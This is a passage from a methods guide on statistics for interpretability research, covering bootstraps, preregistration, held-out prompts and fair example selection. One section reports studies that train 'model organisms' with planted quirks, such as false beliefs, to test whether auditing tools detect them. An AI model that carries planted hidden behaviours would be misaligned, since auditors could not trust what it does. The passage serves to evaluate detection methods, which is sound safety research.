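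The bootstrap cannot make up for a small sample. With three seeds, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the lowest and highest of the three values, because 1 in 27 draws (3.7%) consists of the lowest value three times, and the same is true of the highest. For a symmetric distribution, that range contains the true mean 75% of the time. With five units, the bootstrap interval is typically about a third shorter than the t interval. For a plain average, the formulas are quicker and safer, and Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling is complicated.

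### Redrawing seeds and test examples together

A claim about a training recipe on a kind of prompt has two sources of variation, the training seed and the sample of prompts. The standard bootstrap for covering both in language-model research comes from *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021), although other researchers developed a similar one at the same time for judging summaries. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT, a widely studied Google language model, from different seeds. They distinguish the artifact, which is one trained copy, from the procedure that produced it. Most researchers who study a single copy want to draw conclusions about the procedure.

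The Multi-Bootstrap works on a table with one row per seed and one column per test example. Each round draws rows with replacement, separately draws columns with replacement, and averages the resulting table, so no model has to run again. If the study applies a treatment to each model, the treated and untreated versions use the same drawn rows and columns, which preserves the pairing. If the two groups come from separate training runs, they share only the drawn columns.

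Sellam and colleagues tried it on a measure of gender bias across 60 occupations, where 0 means no correlation between the system's bias and the real gender balance of the jobs. They compared two ways of training on text with swapped pronouns. Training on it from the start gave a bias of 0.192, against 0.256 for adding it in a short final stage. The p-value for this improvement depended on what they redrew:

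| Redrawn | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Someone who redrew only the seeds would have reported a clear improvement. That conclusion would have been correct for these 60 occupations, but the data do not support extending it to others.

The same table works for SAEs, with SAE seeds as rows and templates as columns, but the method's guarantee applies only when there are many of both. Each BERT copy took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's TPU chips, and few interpretability papers have even 25 seeds or 25 templates. With three or five SAE seeds, the Multi-Bootstrap's intervals will be too short because of the weakness described above.

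### Eleven models and 110 pairs

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, the November 2026 study of moving directions between language models, shows how much the resampling unit can matter. Its 11 models make 110 ordered source-target pairs. The table below compares the intervals from resampling pairs with those from resampling models. The first two rows use a between-model map fitted on ordinary questions. The third adds ten ARC questions, with their candidate answers but no labels.

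| Tool | Mean recovery | 95% interval, resampling pairs | 95% interval, resampling models | Range of the five seeds' means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | 54% | 47% to 59% | 37% to 70% | 53% to 55% |
| Correctness direction on ARC | 16% | 2% to 30% | −23% to 46% | 4% to 22% |
| The same with ten ARC questions added | 43% | 31% to 53% | 8% to 69% | 14% to 65% |

In the middle row, the conclusion depends on which unit is resampled. Resampling pairs suggests that the direction transfers a little, but resampling models gives a wider interval that is also consistent with no transfer. The wider interval is the right one because the claim is about models.

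For refusal, the five seeds' means are within two percentage points of one another, but this spread understates the uncertainty of the result. Changing the seed redraws the prompts that define each direction, the data for fitting the map and the random controls. The language models and test prompts stay fixed, so the intervals omit the variation that would come from retraining the models or choosing different test prompts.

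Even 11 models may provide less information than 11 independent ones would, because nine of them belong to three families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma) and models in the same family resemble each other. With the map fitted on ordinary questions, the ARC direction recovered 45% within families and 11% across them. Resampling families would be stricter but, with only five families, very imprecise.

### Correlations

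Interpretability papers often report a correlation, for example between a latent's activity and the size of the model's error. The Pearson coefficient is a sensible measure of linear association for any two quantities with finite variance, but statisticians derive its standard test and interval for bivariate normal data. Activations are often zero with occasional large spikes, so they don't follow that distribution.

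The standard test of zero correlation can fail even in large samples when two quantities are uncorrelated but still related. Suppose the signs of two heads' effects are unrelated, but on one prompt in ten both effects are five times as variable as usual. The correlation is zero, but in a large sample the test would give a significant result at the 5% level about 40% of the time. Simulations sometimes cited to show that non-normality doesn't matter typically draw the two quantities independently, and in that case the test is valid in large samples whatever the distributions. Intervals around a nonzero correlation can be too narrow or too wide.

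A bootstrap over independent units is an imperfect but reasonable default because it avoids the worst errors. Spearman's rank correlation helps check whether a few extreme values produce the result, although it measures association between ranks rather than raw values.

Neither helps if the observations depend on each other. Twenty responses of 5,000 tokens each provide fewer than 100,000 independent observations, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations. The simplest remedy is to compute one correlation per response and treat the twenty correlations as the sample.

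### Varying the analyst's own choices

All these intervals hold analysis choices fixed, such as the corruption method and the metric. *Veridical Data Science* (Yu and Kumbier, 2019) proposes a framework that includes such choices and rests on three principles. Predictability is a reality check, usually a test of whether a model predicts data it has not seen. Computability means the analysis is feasible at the required scale. Stability means the conclusion holds under reasonable changes to the data and the method.

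Their counterpart to a confidence interval is the perturbation interval. The researcher

1. defines the quantity of interest and lists the reasonable alternatives for each choice, with a written justification;
2. discards the alternatives that fail the reality check;
3. computes the quantity for every remaining alternative, on many redrawn versions of the data;
4. reports the spread, for example from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

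If the list contains one method and the only change is redrawing the data, the result is an ordinary bootstrap interval.

For a patching study, the alternatives might be two ways of corrupting the prompt combined with three metrics, which makes six analyses. The reality check could remove any corruption that leaves the model's answer unchanged, since patching would then have nothing to restore. It could also remove SAEs that reconstruct the activations badly. Rerunning an analysis on existing activations takes little compute, but alternatives that need a new SAE soon require more compute than is available.

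A classroom exercise suggests how large this part of the uncertainty can be. In *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, Rewolinski and Yu (2025) compared 19 versions of a dataset on over 43,000 children with head injuries, each cleaned by a different graduate student given the same instructions. When they applied one fixed rule for ordering brain scans to each version, the share of serious injuries that the rule missed ranged from 0.05% to 0.38%. The variance between students was greater than the bootstrap variance within any one student's data. However, a few outliers contributed to that difference, and students may make odder choices than experienced analysts would.

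A perturbation interval has no guaranteed coverage, because the six analyses are not a random sample of all reasonable analyses. A researcher can also shorten the interval by choosing six that are nearly identical. Yu and Kumbier accept that the choice is a matter of judgement and say the researcher must document it so that others can dispute it. That is fair, but it is a reason to report uncertainty from the choice of analysis separately from sampling uncertainty. A paper might give a head's recovery as 0.50, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.58 from resampling templates and a range of 0.31 to 0.66 across the six analyses. If these were merged into one interval, readers could not tell whether reducing the uncertainty requires more templates or a better argument for one of the metrics.

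## Writing down the analysis before seeing the results

In the last example, a head's recovery ranged from 0.31 to 0.66 across six reasonable analyses. A researcher who ran all six and published only the 0.66 would report a correct number, possibly with a correct interval, but still mislead readers about the strength of the evidence. The problem can arise without cheating, even if the researcher ran only one analysis but would have chosen another metric had the data looked different. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths.

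Different experimental and analysis choices can lead to opposite conclusions. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to shift estimates towards a number seen earlier. Across 2,430 combinations of model family, system prompt, question, outlier rule and other choices, the effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could pick three models from different families that all show anchoring, and readers would mistake the selection for a robustness check.

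Preregistration means recording the hypotheses and the analysis plan before seeing the results. Sites such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted time-stamp the plan and let authors keep it private for years, so rivals can't copy it. Authors may depart from the plan if they disclose where and why.

In a registered report, reviewers also judge the plan before the experiment, and the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the outcome, provided the authors follow the plan. This protects against publication bias more than preregistration alone, because an author can preregister a study and never publish it.

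### The record in machine learning

Van Miltenburg and colleagues (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, searched the main archive of papers on natural language processing (NLP) and found only four that mentioned preregistration, two of which shared a plan of their own. They drew up questions for the field, such as which parameter settings the researcher will use and how the researcher will split the data. For error analysis, they also ask which errors the researcher expects and how the researcher will sample the outputs to read. Anyone about to read through SAE latents could usefully answer the same two questions. Van Miltenburg and colleagues favoured registered reports but knew of no NLP journal that offered them.

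Machine learning researchers tried the format at two NeurIPS workshops, where authors submitted a proposal without results and ran the experiments after reviewers had accepted it. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues explain in *The pre-registration workshop* that the usual incentives reward beating the best existing score, so authors leave out negative results and other groups waste time rediscovering them.

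PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020) lists 23 full papers from the first workshop. The second accepted ten proposals, according to the organisers' site, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, but dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021) lists only three papers with results. The other seven teams may have given up or published elsewhere. Either way, this is a poor outcome for a format meant to get every result published. None of the 26 published titles is about mechanistic interpretability. The closest proposal, on measuring how well feature importance methods explain a model, is one of the seven without a listed paper.

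*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) points out that registered reports need qualified reviewers, while preregistration needs only someone to time-stamp a document. Its template has two parts. Before training anything, the researcher fills in the question, the outcome and input variables, the training and test data, any filtering, the metric and the baselines. After choosing a model but before testing it, the researcher records the method, seeds and hyperparameters, whether anyone has already accessed the test data, and any changes to the first part.

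In an observational study, six machine learning PhD students used the template to predict teenage depression from survey answers. Interviewers had to remind several students that the first form required a decision, not a list of options. One student registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the mean and later came to prefer the mode, but kept the mean because of the plan.

Afterwards the interviewers asked the students what they would do if test accuracy came out lower than expected. Three described going back to the test data in ways that could bias the result unless they fully reported doing so. They had just used a protocol designed to prevent this, so filling in a form evidently doesn't teach everyone why it exists. Five of the six students saw benefits, but a study of six students with no comparison group can't show that preregistration makes results more reliable.

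Vaccaro cites suggestive findings from other fields that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Some of the difference could be due to who preregisters, since Hofman and colleagues warn that those researchers may mainly be ones who are already careful.

### Interpretability studies with a registered plan

A few interpretability researchers have preregistered studies. In an earlier, informal example, the members of TurnTrout's team each wrote down predictions before examining a network trained to find cheese in a maze (*Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*). The formal examples below all date from 2026.

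Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, measured how far a small frame of reference rotates when carried around a tiny loop in the activation space of Gemma 2 2B. The prediction was that this rotation, per unit of area, would be greater on planes defined by two active SAE latents than on planes defined by one active and one inactive latent. Richards set a threshold for an effect large enough to matter and fixed four verdicts in advance:

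- corroborated, if the whole 95% interval is above the threshold;
- falsified, if the whole interval is below it;
- inconclusive, if the interval includes it;
- undefined, if the data don't allow the comparison.

The rotation was about 25% smaller on the active planes, with an interval of 14% to 36%, so the verdict was "falsified". Without the plan, it would have been easy to present the reversed result as what the theory had predicted.

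Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, asked whether language models compute intermediate values in arithmetic before writing an answer. One preregistered test failed its positive control because it missed a value that the model was about to write. The test compared how accurately a probe could read different combinations of two numbers, but the probe could read even random combinations 99% to 100% of the time. Shalev Merin designed a replacement test, set its threshold using 420 synthetic datasets with no computed value, and froze the test before trying it on new controls.

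The replacement passed two controls, one in Qwen2.5-7B and one in Mistral-7B. Shalev Merin substituted Mistral for a smaller Qwen model after learning that the smaller model had got 78% of its sums right, short of the 80% the plan required. An appendix gives the status of every analysis, so readers can judge how much the substitution matters.

Other studies departed from their plans in ordinary ways. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) had registered a prompt format that produced 50% accuracy and a bias towards one answer position, so it added answer labels and reported both versions. *Before the Word* (2026), a patching study, had to change which groups it compared because of a stopping rule in its plan. It made the change after the group sizes were known but before the measurements were taken.

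The plan for *Before the Word* was an internal document with a SHA-256 hash. A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, but it doesn't show outsiders when that was. Richards kept the plan in a repository with a public version history, which is better, although authors can set the dates in that history themselves. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* used the OSF, where a third party supplies the date. This is free, so there is little reason to use a weaker method.

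### A plan for a circuit study

Suppose a researcher has searched for an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, using prompts from 20 templates, and found 20 heads that keep 90% of the model's logit difference, with a standard error of 5.6 percentage points. The researcher might write the following plan to confirm this result.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The 20 listed heads, with all the MLPs, reproduce most of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name on IOI sentences |
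| Behaviour | Logit of the indirect object minus logit of the repeated name, at the last token |
| Prompt generator | The attached script, with 100 templates and 100 names, all chosen before the search |
| Held-out prompts | 25 prompts from each of the 80 templates not used in the search, with 50 names not used in it and a stated random seed; prompts that the model gets wrong stay in |
| Corruption method | Replace the output of every other head with its average over 100 sentences from the same template with three unrelated names |
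| Primary metric | Share kept: the circuit's average logit difference divided by the full model's |
| Estimator | Average within each template, then across templates, then divide |
| Number of resamples | 10,000 bootstrap draws of whole templates, giving a 95% interval |
| Threshold for success | The whole interval is between 0.8 and 1.2 |
| Failure | The whole interval is below 0.8 or above 1.2, or more than 10 of 1,000 random sets of 20 heads score closer to 1 than the circuit |
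| Inconclusive | Any other result |
| Undefined | The full model prefers the right name on fewer than 90% of the held-out prompts |
| Secondary analyses | The other five combinations of two corruption methods and three metrics, all reported |
| Already seen | Three searches with two cut-offs, on the 20 search templates only |

There is an upper limit of 1.2 because some heads reduce the logit difference. A circuit that leaves them out can have a larger logit difference than the full model, and then it isn't reproducing the model's behaviour. The limits are a judgement, and other researchers might prefer a lower limit of 0.7 or 0.9, but the exact values matter less than the fact that the researcher can't change them after seeing the results.

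The threshold determines how many templates are needed. With 40 held-out templates, the standard error would be about 0.040, and a circuit whose true share is 90% would have only about a 70% chance of success. With 80 templates, the standard error would be about 0.028 and the chance of success about 95%. The true share is probably below 90%, because the search picked heads that did well on the prompts it used. If the true share is 87%, the chance of success with 80 templates falls to about 70%.

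The failure line deserves the most thought. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) suggests asking how likely the method would be to detect the mechanism's absence if it were absent. The researcher can check this on the search prompts by replacing five important heads in the circuit with random ones. If the damaged circuit still scores above 0.8, the test is too easy to be worth registering.

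Failures can also lead to useful results. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) set numerical thresholds before analysing a small transformer, and it attributes three of its most useful results to thresholds that made failures unmistakable.

### Exploration, cheap pilots and stale plans

Much interpretability work starts without a hypothesis to preregister. Gelman and Loken, quoted by van Miltenburg and colleagues, say that the most important hypotheses in their own applied research came from looking at the data. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, argue that if preregistration became a badge of honour, supervisors might steer students towards safe, confirmatory projects. They would require it only for confirmatory work where a false positive could do serious harm, as in medical or legal applications. Elsewhere in NLP, they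 argue, mistakes do little harm because other researchers soon correct them.

Nobody should try to preregister the search for a circuit. But circuit papers usually go on to claim that the circuit is faithful, and authors can register a test of that claim. Registration also makes sense in interpretability work where a false positive could do serious harm, such as when a developer relies on a probe to decide that a model is safe to release.

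Another objection to preregistration is that pilot runs are cheap and nobody can monitor them. John Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro cites, doubt that preregistration helps much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it more necessary, because authors can try many versions without leaving a record. Vaccaro's template therefore asks how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a study of model behaviour that cost under $5 in computing, answers this kind of question honestly by disclosing in its registration that its authors had already seen one model's accuracy on two benchmarks.

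Registration doesn't stop a dishonest researcher from lying, and this is a bigger problem for circuits than for most experiments because the model and the prompt generator are public. Even if the final seed is secret, a researcher can run the script with other seeds and learn roughly what the final result will be. A better safeguard is for someone else to write the held-out templates after registration. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a stricter procedure in which researchers register a prediction before generating the test data, then test it blind on held-out models.

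Plans do become outdated, as the failed control and the unusable prompt format show. Vaccaro proposes a staged plan with conditional rules, such as switching to harder items from a reserve set if pilot accuracy is above 90%. Researchers can add dated amendments for problems they didn't foresee. Outdated plans should also be a smaller problem in interpretability than in medicine, where trials can take years. The whole experiment in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* takes under 30 minutes per model, so a researcher can write the plan one day and have the result the next.

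Rubin (2020), in *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?*, questions whether the problem requires preregistration. Rubin argues that readers can treat a p-value as conditional on the analysis used, which makes the other analyses the researcher could have run irrelevant. That works if the researcher chose the analysis for a reason unrelated to the outcome, such as dropping a corruption method because it left the model's answers unchanged, but not if they chose a metric because it gave the largest effect.

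### Exploring on one set of prompts and confirming on another

A researcher can get much of the benefit without a registry by exploring freely on one set of prompts, then freezing the analysis and running it once on another set. The second run avoids the selection bias that comes from searching. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has any effect and their estimated effects are independent. The largest estimate will still be, on average, about 2.6 standard errors above zero, but the same head's expected estimate on fresh prompts is zero.

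The two sets must not share templates, because a chance result that depends on a template in the first set can then recur in the second. When data are scarce, splitting them makes the estimates from both halves less precise. With generated prompts, the main extra work is writing more templates.

Several studies have fixed at least part of their analysis before seeing the results. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) compared two ways of scoring neuron explanations on a pilot of 40, then fixed the test and wrote down three possible outcomes before extending the comparison to 400. *HiPACE* (2026) studied feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over cases that a more general one should cover. Its preregistered measure gave a correlation of +0.41, opposite in sign to the prediction, and the authors traced this to the size of the groups of related features. They developed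 a new measure on one part of the data and froze it before scoring the rest.

A finding can also disappear when an experiment is repeated with more data. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), which includes a preregistered patching experiment, lists its negative results in an appendix. One is a relationship that appeared with 10 simulated worlds but was no longer significant with 50 (p = 0.14).

A researcher has to run the confirmatory test only once. If the test has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a researcher who keeps drawing fresh sets of prompts until one passes, up to a limit of five, has a 23% chance of a false success. A script can produce new prompts indefinitely, so the paper should state how many sets the researcher tried.

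Splitting the prompts doesn't correct for the choice of method. If one metric gives a recovery of 0.66 and another gives 0.31, the first will probably give about 0.66 on the held-out prompts too. Reporting every reasonable analysis shows that disagreement, but if the researcher picks the best head and then runs all six analyses on the same prompts, all six estimates may be too high because the head may have scored best partly by luck.

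Vaccaro suggests registering the full set of analyses, with a rule for combining them. The plan above comes close, since it names one primary analysis and commits the researcher to reporting the other five on the same held-out prompts. Running all six on GPT-2 small takes little extra compute. If only one safeguard is possible, fresh prompts matter most for a researcher who has searched 24,576 latents for the best one. Reporting all six analyses tells readers more when the study measures one head chosen in advance and the head's recovery varies more across methods than across templates.

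## Choosing the prompts and examples to show

Even a preregistered study can mislead readers about what is typical if it shows only the clearest of the prompts or latents examined.

### What a case study can establish

A case study examines one behaviour in detail, often on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". The researchers wanted to know whether the model planned the rhyme beforehand or chose it only when it reached the end of the line.

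Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's MLPs with a network of sparsely active units, similar to SAE latents, and traced which units led to the output. The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph. Units for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line began. They then intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" units, the model wrote a second line ending in "habit" instead. Steering towards "green" affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

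This is strong evidence that the model planned this rhyme. One clear case is enough to refute the claim that language models never plan ahead, but it can't show how often they do. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs", and they found units for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, either the model didn't plan or the tool missed the plan.

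Later studies examined how common planning is. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave a testable definition of planning, which requires that the model represent a future word at an earlier position and that this representation influence the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that steering changed the rhyme in the larger Qwen-3 models (8 to 14 billion parameters). *What's the plan?* (2026) found some evidence of planning even in the smallest models it considered. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all of them, but steering at the line break worked only in a few. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 couplets, tested them on another 200, and found that the signal at the line break grew with model size. The general finding that models plan has held up well, but planning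 at the line break occurs only in some models.

### Top-activating examples and the BERT illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that interpreting a neuron only from the texts that activate it most can be misleading. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer had a different pattern in each source of text. Among Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking things out of a coat, pocket or briefcase.

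To test how general this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues took the ten top-activating sentences for randomly chosen neurons and for random directions in BERT's activation space, and mixed these sets with sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set without knowing which kind it was.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
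|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The annotators seldom agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so they weren't just imagining patterns. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is poor evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

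Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close to each other, and so to share a topic. But they found some directions that tracked the same words in more than one dataset, so they advise checking every interpretation on several datasets.

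Top examples also leave out weak activations. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) warns that some of its plots may contain an illusory gap because they show only the samples with the strongest activations.

### Prompts on which the model or the method succeeded

Circuit studies often concentrate on prompts that the model answers correctly. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain how the model does the task, but the circuit may then fail to explain the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang (2026) compared IOI circuits with GPT-2 small separately on prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. The circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

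An overall average can hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors. If a model gets 1% of prompts wrong, a circuit that matches 98% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones agrees with the model 97.2% of the time. Zhang found that restoring some omitted heads raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on held-out prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. A researcher who looked only at correct answers would have had no reason to search for those heads.

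Authors can also select prompts on which their own method worked. Lindsey and colleagues are unusually open about this, stating that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, and that their published cases are successes and so a biased sample. Without that statement, a reader who saw only successful cases might assume that the method usually works.

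The figure is still only a rough impression. Lindsey and colleagues say it is difficult to quantify precisely, and they don't give the number of prompts with it. If the figure came from 5 out of 20 prompts, the 95% Wilson interval would be 11% to 47%, compared with 20% to 31% for 50 out of 200.

### The best of many latents

Suppose four latents all have a true score of 0.5, and measurement error is equally likely to add or subtract 0.1. A researcher who picks the highest will report 0.6 unless all four come out low (a 1 in 16 chance). On a retest, the chosen latent will score 0.5 on average. The researcher picked it because its error was positive, but the error on the retest is equally likely to be positive or negative.

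Usually the latents do differ, so the winner is partly good and partly lucky. If true scores and errors both follow normal distributions, the expected retest score is

$$\text{mean} + r\,(\text{score} - \text{mean}), \qquad r = \frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of true scores} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

Here the mean is the average over all latents. Because *r* is also the correlation between two independent scoring runs, a researcher can estimate it by scoring every latent twice.

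Take 1,000 latents whose true scores have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05:

| Standard deviation of the error | *r* | Expected best score | Expected score on retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

The two rows differ because scoring each latent on four times as many independent examples halves the error. The reported score falls from 0.86 to 0.73, but the researcher ends up with a better latent. A more impressive best example in a paper may therefore just reflect less careful measurement.

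Correcting for the number of latents tested makes chance findings rarer but doesn't remove this inflation, so the published score should come from fresh data.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that choosing the latents with the largest effect when removed often yields ones that depend on the SAE's training seed. These latents mainly reconstruct a single dominant component of the activations. Retesting the same SAE won't reveal that they depend on the seed.

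### The choice of test model

Researchers also choose which model to demonstrate a method on. Many use a model organism, a language model that researchers have deliberately trained to behave in some unusual way. Because they know what the trained behavior is, they can check whether the method finds it.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the result depends on the training recipe. They gave models of about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. The seven recipes included fine-tuning on sample conversations, fine-tuning on documents that contain the quirk, and mixing the quirk into the data for one of the original training stages. They made 61 models in all, adjusting the training so that models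 with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

One of the four methods they tested was the logit lens, which converts a model's internal activations directly into scores for the next token. They applied it to the difference between each trained model's activations and the original model's, then added up the probability of tokens related to the quirk. For the submarine quirk, the total was 0.034 with the blended recipe and 0.687 with fine-tuning on conversations alone, even though the two models mentioned submarines at similar rates (80.5% and 75.2% of the test prompts).

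Those totals come from the last of the model's 16 layers. One layer earlier, the order was reversed, with 0.012 for the blended recipe and 0.003 for the conversations. Researchers who tested one model at one layer could have concluded either that the logit lens exposes the quirk or that the lens barely detects it.

No recipe was consistently the easiest to interpret across the three quirks, though the blended one was often among the hardest. Quirks were even harder to find after distillation, in which a different model learns from the quirky model's answers. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in the trained models and 16.3% of the time in models distilled from them.

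Retraining with the data in three different orders changed the scores little, which suggests that the gaps between recipes aren't just training noise. But Szablewski and colleagues did this only for the cake quirk, which their methods were poor at finding, so its scores had less room to vary.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of these models and found that some recipes had damaged ordinary abilities. One cake model showed its quirk as often as another but repeated itself in normal chat. The logit lens worked better on less damaged models, with a correlation of 0.76 between its success and the models' scores on a general knowledge test. If the 19 models were independent, the 95% interval for this correlation would be roughly 0.5 to 0.9. The real uncertainty is greater because the models share three quirks and seven recipes.

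The two studies leave it unclear whether artificial training makes a method look too good or too bad. Szablewski and colleagues suspect that the usual training recipes make quirks unrealistically easy to find, while the results of Wang, Bau and Wallace suggest that damage from training can make them harder to find. Until researchers know which test models resemble a model that developed a bad behaviour naturally, a result from one recipe is a case study, even if it covers many prompts. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models from many recipes and reporting how often each model shows the behaviour.

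### The case for picked examples

Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, defend striking examples as evidence. They argue that some patterns are too intricate to be noise or an artefact of the instrument, and they call this the "signal of structure". Robert Hooke didn't need error bars when he published drawings of cells seen through a microscope in the 17th century. The cells would have been a real discovery even if he had looked at hundreds of dull objects and left them out.

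They also distrust summary statistics in a young field, because researchers can measure a number very precisely without knowing whether it tracks what they care about. In their own team's work, a new way of training sparse dictionaries of features scored better on summary statistics. The team realised that these statistics were misleading only when it inspected the features.

This is a good defence of claims that something exists, provided that the structure comes from the network. Olah and Jermyn set that condition and admit that researchers can very easily fool themselves. The BERT example doesn't meet the condition. The patterns were real, but they were no evidence about the neurons because random directions showed them just as often.

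In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show how much work a convincing case study can take. They give seven arguments that certain neurons in an image classifier detect curves. For example, they examined images that activated the neurons only moderately, tested the neurons on artificial curves, and set weights by hand to build a curve detector that behaved much like the original. They still don't rule out rare cases in which something else activates the neurons. They call their evidence that the same features form in other networks "anecdotal".

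Critics think the field relies too much on such cases. Morcos and Leavitt, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that intuition built on individual examples has sometimes led to illusory progress. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, point out that unselected visualisations of what activates a neuron often look abstract and strange, and that researchers keep finding exceptions to the simple roles claimed for neurons and circuits.

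Hand-picked examples can also steer research in the wrong direction, because if readers judge methods by their best results, researchers will develop methods that excel in the best case. Someone who relies on a method to find dangerous behaviour needs it to work in the average case, and preferably in the worst. Lindsey and colleagues concede that finding no problem in a model with their method would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

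The defence therefore covers claims that a mechanism exists, but not claims that a method works reliably or that most latents are interpretable. Those are claims about rates, which need a random sample.

### Drawing and reporting a fair sample

1. *Define the population.* It might be every latent active on at least one token in 10,000, or every IOI prompt that a script can generate. Any filter belongs in the definition. If the study drops prompts that the model gets wrong, its claims apply only to the rest.
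2. *Decide what counts as a success* before looking at the sample.
3. *Sample at random, with a stated seed.* To interpret a latent, take texts from its whole range of activity and from more than one dataset. Mixing in random texts, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, shows how readily the annotators find patterns.
4. *State how many examples you examined*, including those from abandoned attempts.
5. *Show failures beside successes.* A picked example can stay in the paper if the caption identifies it as picked. Methods that fail count too: Szablewski and colleagues report in an appendix that only 1 of 12 models cleared the noise threshold on their main SAE test.

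For example, a paper might state that its authors drew 40 latents at random from 1,200 and that two annotators agreed on a description for 26 of them, or 65% (with a 95% interval of 50% to 78%). The main figure could show the first four latents drawn, with all 40 in an appendix.

A sample with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate were 14%, 20 random prompts would contain no failures about 5% of the time, since $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. This makes 14% the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For *n* random prompts with no failures, the bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$.

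| Random prompts, none of which failed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With one failure in 20, the bound rises to 22%. The prompts must be independent, so 20 sentences from the same template don't qualify. The formula also doesn't apply to hand-picked prompts, because 20 successes from an unknown number of attempts put no useful limit on the failure rate.

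Examining 20 random prompts is feasible even with slow methods. Lindsey and colleagues say that, when their method works, the overall picture for a prompt is usually clear within one to two hours. At that rate, 20 prompts would take 20 to 40 hours, plus time for follow-up experiments.

Random sampling is a poor way to study rare failures. If a model gets 1% of prompts wrong, a random sample of 20 prompts has an 82% chance of containing no errors. It is better to collect a separate set of errors and report the results for that set separately, as Zhang did.

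*Sparse Transformer* (2026) shows how to put a hand-picked example in context. After presenting one circuit, it extracted circuits for 15 more prompts, with a limit of 50 neurons each. Fifteen of the 16 circuits reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95, and 14 did at a fixed size of 20 neurons. Removing the 20-neuron circuit cut the probability of the right word to a fifth or less for only 11 of the 16 prompts, which suggests that other parts of the network can often do the same job.

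These counts are far more informative than the original circuit alone, but even in a random sample, 11 out of 16 would have a 95% interval of 44% to 86%. The model also gave the right word a probability of at least 80% on each of the 15 added prompts, so the results may not hold for prompts where that probability is lower.

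## Testing whether a circuit survives new prompts and settings

Even when the prompts are a random sample, a second sample may produce a different circuit. Méloux and colleagues treat a circuit as a statistical estimate and measured how much it changed when they resampled the prompts or changed a setting.

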